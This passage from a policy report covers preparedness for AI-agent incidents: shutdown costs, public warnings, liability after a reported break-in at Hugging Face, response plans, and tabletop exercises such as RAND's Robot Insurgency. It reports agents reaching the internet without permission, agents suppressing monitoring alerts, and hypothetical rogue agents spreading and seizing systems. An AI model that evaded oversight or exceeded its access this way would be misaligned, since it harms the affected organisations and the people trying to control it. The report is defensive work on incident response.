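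Responders to an agent incident could not rely on repairing each machine once, because agents might attack it again by another route. In the CrowdStrike outage, the company knew what was wrong within hours, and machines stayed fixed once repaired. However, a shared AI model could be easier to restore than the computers of CrowdStrike's customers. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it back on for everyone without sending people to repair 8.5 million machines, although it would be hard to know that doing so was safe.

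### Preparing to live through a shutdown

Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Jackson expects AI agents to cause many such accidents, mostly well short of catastrophe, and argues that countries able to absorb them will gain an advantage over countries that merely develop AI first.

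Jackson illustrates this with a country that adopts advanced AI later than the leader but suffers 5% less damage from it. Whether that is enough to catch up depends on how large the damage is. If AI brings a country $100 billion in benefits and $97 billion in damage, cutting the damage by 5% raises the net gain from $3 billion to almost $8 billion. If the damage is only $20 billion, the same cut raises the net gain from $80 billion to $81 billion. His competitive argument is therefore strongest in futures where AI does the most damage.

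His practical advice covers everyone from households to national governments. People who let an agent manage their money should keep a second account that the agent cannot access. Companies should include AI failures in their plans for staying open, and limit how many orders an agent can place per hour. Data centres should be able to isolate one customer's agents without disconnecting the rest. Local emergency managers should find out whether they may legally cut off a building's power or network, and whether they would know which one to cut off.

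Most of these measures work even when nobody knows who caused the incident, which is an advantage because attribution can take a long time. But a company may pay for protection and still suffer because its suppliers did not, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. Jackson cites a solution that researchers suggested after the September 11 attacks, in which businesses form coalitions, and says regional or national leadership could also help.

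Gruetzemacher is more concerned with how people would survive the response, above all a deliberate shutdown of networks or power. His priorities are food, medicines and backup electricity. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. However, he says no state has acted on their findings, and he doubts that secret government plans are as good as people hope.

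He also argues, though Jackson does not, that leaders will be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they know society can survive it, so stockpiles and backup systems would indirectly reduce the risk from rogue AI. He applies this argument to agents that resist control, since automatic circuit breakers don't need a leader's approval.

Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown would cost $100 billion and would prevent $500 billion of damage if the threat is real. Officials should order it if they think the chance of a real threat is above 20%. If preparation halves the cost of a shutdown, the threshold falls to 10%.

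Now suppose that they face ten alarms over several years, each with a 15% chance of being real. Unprepared officials never order a shutdown and expect to lose

10 × 0.15 × $500 billion = $750 billion

Prepared officials order one every time, at a total cost of

10 × $50 billion = $500 billion

The country saves $250 billion, minus what it spent on preparing, but eight or nine of the ten shutdowns will probably have been unnecessary. If officials are too easily alarmed and act when the true chance is only 5%, they spend $500 billion to prevent $250 billion of damage, and the country would have been better off with leaders who were afraid to act.

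California's largest electricity company, PG&E, has
 shut off power too readily in the past. In 2018 one of its lines started a fire that killed 85 people, and the company soon filed for bankruptcy. In October 2019 it cut power to more than 900,000 homes and businesses at once in windy weather. Another fire could have exposed PG&E to enormous claims, whereas customers bore most of the losses from the blackout. The state regulator later penalised the company $106 million for handling that autumn's shutoffs badly. PG&E has since installed equipment that lets it cut power to smaller areas.

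This supports Gruetzemacher's prediction that shutdowns will happen sooner if they are less disruptive, but what matters is the disruption the decision-makers themselves would face. Ministers with generators and guarded food stores might feel ready for a shutdown that dialysis patients would not survive. Preparation is still worthwhile, since the same food stocks and manual controls help in storms and ordinary cyberattacks. But a government should check whether its preparations protect the people most at risk, and openly decide how much evidence a shutdown requires so that leaders don't accept weaker evidence as they grow more comfortable.

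### Informing people when messages may be false

Disaster researchers have found since the 1950s that mass panic is rare, but officials sometimes hold back bad news because they fear it. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli found that people seldom flee wildly unless they believe that danger is immediate, their escape route is closing and nobody will help them. When hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center in 2001, more than 99% of the people below the impact floors got out, and many helped strangers on the stairs. The researchers Lee Clarke and Caron Chess include officials' exaggerated fear of the public in what they call "elite panic".

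Rushes to buy goods or withdraw money are more common. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. Anyone who expected others to withdraw their money had good reason to go first. If payments fail, people need to hear quickly whether their deposits are safe, where they can get cash and when cards should work again. Keeping some cash at home also helps. In 2025 the Dutch central bank advised households to keep €70 for each adult and €30 for each child, to cover about three days.

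Officials can be slow to correct a false alert even when the networks are working. At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. Officials established within about three minutes that there was no missile, but the agency had no correction ready to send, and the governor later admitted that he had not known his Twitter password. The agency posted a denial on Twitter at 8:20 but did not send a correction to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

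Emergency offices can write cancellation messages in advance and let the duty officer send them. But during an agent incident, someone might forge a cancellation to make people ignore a true warning. Officials should therefore send each warning and correction in the same words through at least two separate systems, such as phone alerts and broadcast radio.

Criminals also exploit confusion, and within hours of the CrowdStrike outage they had set up websites offering fake fixes. Jackson warns that people may use AI to impersonate government staff and commit fraud after a disaster. A familiar voice on the phone is no longer good proof of identity, so company staff need a known number to call back or a phrase agreed in person.

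A government can tell the public beforehand which radio frequency it will use and when, and what it will never say. Sweden's official crisis booklet, sent to every household, warns that any report that the country has stopped resisting an invader is false. In March 2022, Ukraine's government predicted a forged video of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. One appeared two weeks later, and few people seem to have believed it. For an AI incident, officials could say in advance that they will never send a link for reconnecting a device or ask for a password.

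If phones and the Internet are down, battery-powered radios will reach the most people. Local officials can put up printed notices at shops, clinics and fire stations, and send staff to people who depend on medical equipment. Each notice should show when it was issued and when the next one is due, so that readers can recognise old information. It should also list what officials don't yet know. Research on warnings has long found that people check with others before acting, and they will trust a source more if it has not had to retract a confident claim.

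### Who pays

Victims of a technology failure often bear most of the losses themselves. Delta put its losses from the CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike said their contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead. AI companies' contracts commonly limit liability too. Such limits do not normally bind outsiders like Hugging Face, but an outsider must find out whose agents did the damage and usually has to prove that the company was careless.

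Insurance covers only part of the losses from a large incident. The insurer Parametrix estimated that cyber policies would cover no more than 10% to 20% of large US companies' losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Payment can also depend on who was behind an incident. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion after the NotPetya cyberattack, but its insurers refused to pay because Western governments had blamed the Russian military and the policies excluded acts of war. Merck won in a New Jersey appeals court in 2023 and settled the next year. The insurance market Lloyd's of London now requires cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. After an incident involving AI agents, a victim might wait years for investigators to decide whether a state had ordered it.

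California's suit against OpenAI over the July break-in is the main test so far of a developer's liability for what its agents do. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on November 16, 2026. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of being a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that unreasonably harms a whole community. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and new safeguards it has produced since July.

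Public nuisance claims can bring in large sums. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California case over lead paint, which was present in homes across the state. But California law requires a nuisance to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the July attack mainly hurt one company. Bonta therefore stresses the danger to infrastructure and the public. An AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him as calling the attack one of "80 known incidents". If the state can document those incidents, it can better argue that the danger extends beyond Hugging Face.

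The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm it caused, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission about six weeks before the attack. The company will presumably answer that nobody had seen agents do anything on this scale.

OpenAI was testing the experimental model internally, but in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of states says that OpenAI "released" it in July. This difference could also matter, because laws on defective products mostly apply to things a company supplies to others.

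Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. It cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper on how hard capable models are to supervise. Other developers may decide to publish less as a result. A court could discourage this by treating concealment more severely than an honest report of the same failure.

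Even if California wins, neither remedy that Boone describes would directly compensate the companies that agents have damaged. In a much larger incident, the developer might not have enough money to pay everyone. Jackson suggests looking at how the United States handled losses from terrorism after 2001, when insurers began to withdraw coverage and the government agreed to share the largest losses. The loss-sharing programme would probably not cover an accident involving AI agents, because it applies only to acts that people commit to coerce the public or the government. Congress also created a fund that paid about $7 billion to those injured on September 11 and the families of the dead, most of whom gave up the right to sue the airlines. Such a fund pays people much sooner than a court would, but taxpayers bear the cost.

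The American nuclear industry's insurance scheme is one model for making AI developers bear more of the cost. Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the reactor operators contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. Large AI developers could fund a similar pool, which would also give each of them a reason to care about the others' safety. The pool would work less well for open-weight models, whose publishers may earn little from them and whose users may be impossible to find. Governments would probably still have to pay for damage from these models and cover the costs of any shutdown that governments ordered.

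## Testing whether a company or country is prepared

A government with emergency powers, foreign contacts and backup equipment can still lose the first day of an incident because nobody knows who is authorized to use them. It can settle that in advance in a written plan, then rehearse the plan to see whether it works.

### What a plan has to settle

The table gives possible answers for an invented electricity company that uses AI agents to schedule repairs.

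| Item | What the plan could specify | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An agent creates an account or contacts a system outside its task | Staff argue about whether the event is serious |
| **Decision-maker** | The duty manager may stop every agent | Staff wait for a director to wake up |
| **Deputies** | Two named people take over in turn if the manager doesn't answer within ten minutes | One person's holiday delays everyone |
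| **Contacts** | Night-time numbers for the model's developer, the cloud provider and the regulator, printed on paper | Staff look for the numbers on a network they have just switched off |
| **Permitted measures** | The manager may cut off the agents but not the engineers' control systems | Somebody stops too little, or causes a blackout |
| **Restart conditions** | Someone outside the repair team confirms the cause and checks that the agents have no access left | Managers restart the agents because repairs are piling up |

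Triggers are probably the hardest part of a response plan to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception, and recommends agreeing on the response before a system crosses a critical threshold. Staff can check within minutes whether an agent has done something forbidden, such as creating an account, but to know whether it is scheming they would have to judge its intentions. A plan could have staff stop an agent immediately if it does something forbidden and investigate if it shows signs of deception.

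Without contacts in place, those who detect a crisis may be unable to warn the people at risk. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* warns against waiting for an AI equivalent of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, when a lack of preparation multiplied the harm. Scientists at a warning centre in Hawaii detected the earthquake within minutes but had hardly any contacts in the countries at risk. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, where more than 30,000 people died.

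A plan that nobody has rehearsed may fail. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, held a meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), its summary of the meeting, explains that many organisations have plans for AI incidents, but their staff may never have practised them or may have forgotten the training. They may also not know which other teams they depend on, or whether their communication channels work under pressure.

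GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, discovered such a problem in January 2017, after one of its engineers accidentally deleted data from its main database. None of the company's five methods of copying or backing up data was working properly. GitLab lost about six hours of data, and would have lost more if the engineer had not happened to make a copy earlier that day for another purpose. A practice restoration would have revealed the faults with little effort.

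Plans for AI incidents also go out of date quickly. China's standards committee published a draft of its AI emergency guide in December 2024 and the final version nine months later, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). If the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, that length grows almost sixfold in nine months. A plan written for agents that lose track of a task after an hour may be useless against agents that can keep working for longer, so companies and countries should review their plans several times a year.

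### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players, who included analysts and current and former officials, took the roles of the US president's most senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to him.

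In the first half, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power suppliers. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and other countries report similar attacks. The government does not know who is responsible.

The second half takes place a week later. Investigators have established that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

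In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent could spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so blaming China by mistake could have ruled out the cooperation it needed.

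Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. Not knowing made them favour more aggressive action, including measures that would themselves disrupt services.

In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down the systems most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Such a list includes water as a sector but does not identify which pumping station to disconnect. The players also had no estimate of the harm a shutdown would do, and many of the machines belonged to private companies or came from abroad.

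They wanted experts who could quickly analyse an AI model, trace an attack and design countermeasures. Many pointed out that most people with these skills work for AI companies, so some suggested a standing arrangement with the companies instead of a government team. However, a company would have a conflict of interest if its own model were under suspicion.

By the second half, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. They discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group realised that it could no longer trust the phone networks it would need to coordinate a counterattack. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, they disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous robots. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that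 people would destroy machines needed for the recovery.

Players did find some measures that they would take whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, including command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised
- preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

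Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, though they carry some risk. Isolating the wrong data centre would cut off innocent customers, and China might mistake sudden activity in American military networks for preparation for war. But officials could begin all three while investigators were still working, so these options are a good starting point for a plan.

### How much the exercise can show

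Only 50 people took part across the four runs, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations and 17 were current or former officials. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth run, which had no analysts, and only one was in the third. The findings that came up in every run are the most reliable, because a group made up entirely of officials reached them too. These include the importance of attribution, the wish for a targeted shutdown and the need for a channel to China.

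The researchers wrote the scenario and chose to emphasise loss of control. They also made small changes between runs, and later decided from written notes which needs the players had expressed or implied. Players could ask for anything without having to pay for it, so the exercise does not show what a government should buy first. RAND planned further runs in which some players could trace the attack quickly, and these could show whether faster tracing leads to better decisions.

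The second half was also easier than reality in one way, because the players learned for certain that AI agents were to blame. This took a week in the scenario, which seems plausible. In July 2026, confirming that agents were responsible took nine days from their first access to Hugging Face's servers, even with two cooperative companies comparing evidence. If the developer were hostile or silent, officials might have to act for much longer without knowing the cause.

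### Where other exercises agree

The US government held its first AI incident exercise in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that it lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts from governments and companies. The organisers did not reveal what incident they simulated. Such secrecy is normal, but it prevents other organisations from learning from the exercise.

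*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers responding to criminals who were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, after which pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

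The ministers had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and they debated what counted as one when they could have been responding. Somani and colleagues had found the same gap for loss of control. The ministers had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was, and they did not know how exposed their infrastructure was. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

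The American and European players therefore lacked much the same things: independent experts, an assessment of vulnerable systems and a quick way to cooperate with other countries. Attribution mattered less in the European exercise because the ministers knew from the start that criminals were using FlowGPT. It may have mattered more in the Robot Insurgency exercise largely because that scenario was built around an unknown attacker.

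RAND has also run a much larger series about biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants in total, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Although the danger was different, these players also wanted to learn of a problem sooner.

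RAND's Robot Insurgency and European exercises both used its "Day After" format, in which a crisis gets worse between two discussions. Some of the agreement between them may come from this shared design, so exercises by other organisations are valuable. The Canadian government and CIGI, a think tank, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately, though it describes its findings as preliminary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a workshop in Washington where participants had to act on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control. Officials would probably face a situation closer to this than to a confirmed attack by rogue agents.

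### What the main proposals would have ready

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, describes three hypothetical emergencies: a system escapes control, a foreign actor steals a model, and users get around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first, worried employees of an AI company do not know whom in government to contact. The proposed remedies include a hotline staffed by AI experts, regular government interviews with employees, and auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. An auditor at OpenAI might have heard about the agents' message board in May 2026, when one team already knew about it.

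Apollo Research's playbook, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), deals mostly with what people let an AI system do in the first place. In its example, an assistant that manages someone's email does not need general internet access and can archive messages instead of deleting them. With these limits, the assistant can do less damage if it malfunctions, and the owner can undo more of that damage. Stix and colleagues also call for emergency response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect, but they leave the contents of those plans to others.

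Boudreaux, Vermeer and two RAND colleagues had already outlined such planning in *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning* (2025). Boudreaux and Vermeer also worked on the Robot Insurgency exercise, whose players asked for a detailed plan, so the two publications are not independent evidence that such a plan is needed.

Some experts at The Future Society's meeting wanted governments to require a tested response plan before a company releases a high-risk system. They also wanted governments to have emergency powers with explicit thresholds and named leaders. These proposals had notable support but not consensus. The Future Society stresses that even with the new reporting laws, no US federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

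| Proposal | What would be ready when an incident began | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | An emergency unit, a hotline, auditors, plans with triggers, and regular drills | A means of shutting systems down, which is not among the ten recommendations |
| Stix and colleagues | Agents with only the access and permissions they need | The details of an emergency plan |
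| The Future Society | Rehearsed plans, emergency powers and circuit breakers | Agreement on where to set the thresholds |
| Gruetzemacher | Containment measures for three classes of incident, and supplies for surviving a shutdown | A way to recognise which type of incident is under way |

The proposals fit together fairly well because they deal with different stages. A government that adopted only one would still have a serious gap. For example, if it had only the hotline that Wasil and colleagues propose, officials could learn about runaway agents within an hour but have no quick way to stop them.

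### A readiness test for an imagined country

A country can test itself by timing each stage of a realistic exercise. In this invented case, agents on rented servers are disrupting hospitals, payroll companies and local councils. They have affected 10 organisations at the start, and the number doubles every six hours until officials contain them. Technicians can restore 160 organisations a day. The exercise gives these times:

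- **Detect:** 12 hours until the reports reach somebody who recognises a common cause.
- **Decide:** 18 hours to find the responsible minister, get legal advice and agree on a measure.
- **Contain:** 6 hours for cloud companies to carry out the order.
- **Restore:** 4 days to get every organisation working again.

The first three stages take 36 hours, long enough for six doublings, so the agents affect

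10 × 2^6 = 640 organisations

and restoring them takes 640 ÷ 160 = 4 days. To measure the disruption, the examiners add up how long each organisation is out of action. One organisation out of action for one day counts as one organisation-day. The total is about 1,510, of which roughly 230 come before containment and 1,280 during restoration.

Restoration looks like the main problem because it takes nearly three-quarters of the time. The examiners check this by halving one delay at a time.

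| Change | Organisations affected | Days to restore them all | Total disruption in organisation-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 4 | 1,510 |
| Detect in 6 hours instead of 12 | 320 | 2 | 430 |
| Decide in 9 hours instead of 18 | 226 | 1.4 | 240 |
| Contain in 3 hours instead of 6 | 453 | 2.8 | 800 |
| Double the number of technicians | 640 | 2 | 870 |

The delay in deciding has the largest effect. Halving it removes about 84% of the disruption, while doubling the number of technicians removes 42%. An hour saved in detection or containment would help just as much as an hour saved in deciding, but deciding takes the longest of the three. It may also be the easiest to shorten. The government could name deputies, have lawyers draft the order in advance, and let an official suspend the accounts for a day while ministers discuss the next step.

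If the agents had instead disrupted all 640 organisations at once and then stopped spreading, halving the restoration time would have reduced the disruption by 29%, and halving the decision time by only 11%. A country should therefore test itself against both an incident that spreads and one that hits many organisations at once.

Slowing the agents down helps more than halving any of the delays. If the number of affected organisations doubled every 12 hours instead of every six, the agents would reach only 80 in the same 36 hours, and the total disruption would fall to about 70 organisation-days. This is a good argument for the limits on access and permissions that Stix and colleagues recommend, although nobody knows how much such limits would slow a capable agent.

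Response times mean little if everyone is expecting the exercise to start. Examiners could start it on a Sunday night, rule that the minister is on a plane, and forbid the use of the normal phone network. Announcing that accounts would be suspended doesn't show that anyone can suspend them, so examiners should make people do the work where it is safe, for example by calling the cloud company's emergency number and suspending a harmless test account.

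A company can run a similar test by asking staff to find and stop every copy of a harmless agent without telling them how many there are. Such a test could have shown OpenAI before July 2026 that it had no tool for doing this.

### Preparation against prevention

Money spent on rehearsals is not available for making AI systems safer or for monitoring them. Imagine a country with a 10% chance each year of an incident that costs $50 billion. For $200 million, it can either prepare well enough to reduce the damage by 30% or improve prevention enough to cut the chance to 8%. The expected savings are

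Preparation: 0.10 × 0.30 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion
Prevention: 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion

Prevention and preparation are both worth buying at these prices. But if better prevention had already cut the chance to 1%, the same preparation would save only $150 million a year, less than it costs. Prevention also matters more, relative to preparation, for incidents from which people could never regain control.

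Stix and colleagues give a reason why prevention alone is unlikely to be enough. Even if developers learned to give AI systems the right goals, ordinary malfunctions would still happen, so every use of a system with enough access and ability to cause a loss of control would carry some risk. If each of 100 such uses had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be

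1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Halving the risk of each use would still leave a 39% chance. A loss of control may still be avoidable, because the risk per use could fall quickly enough to keep the total small. But after the July break-in, CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) predicted more incidents of the same kind, and it would be rash to plan as if there will be none.

The Future Society's experts disagreed about how much to require before any harm has occurred. Some argued that companies should anticipate plausible incidents before releasing a system, because certain harms spread quickly and cannot be undone. Others replied that such requirements are speculative, burdensome and politically hard to sustain. This objection is fairly strong when a requirement would hold back a useful product because of an imagined disaster, but much weaker when the company would have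 to keep an emergency number and practise switching the product off, which would cost little even if nothing went wrong.

### False confidence

Preparation could make people take greater risks. A company that has passed an exercise might release a more dangerous model because it believes it can always stop the model. A minister might point to a long plan as a reason not to regulate.

Countries rated as well prepared for a pandemic can still fare badly in one. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an assessment of 195 countries, ranked the United States first and Britain second for preparedness. Both had very high death tolls from COVID-19. Britain had rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, but much of the work that the exercise recommended was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived. The public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

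An honest exercise can make people more cautious. Many players in the Robot Insurgency exercise, for example, concluded that existing capabilities would not be enough. False confidence is more likely when the people being tested write the scenario, choose the date and mark their own performance. Outside examiners could do all three, publish how long each stage took, and repeat the test a few months later to see whether the faults had been fixed. They should also state which agents the exercise simulated, because a company that stops one obedient test agent in ten minutes learns little about whether it could stop a thousand that resist.
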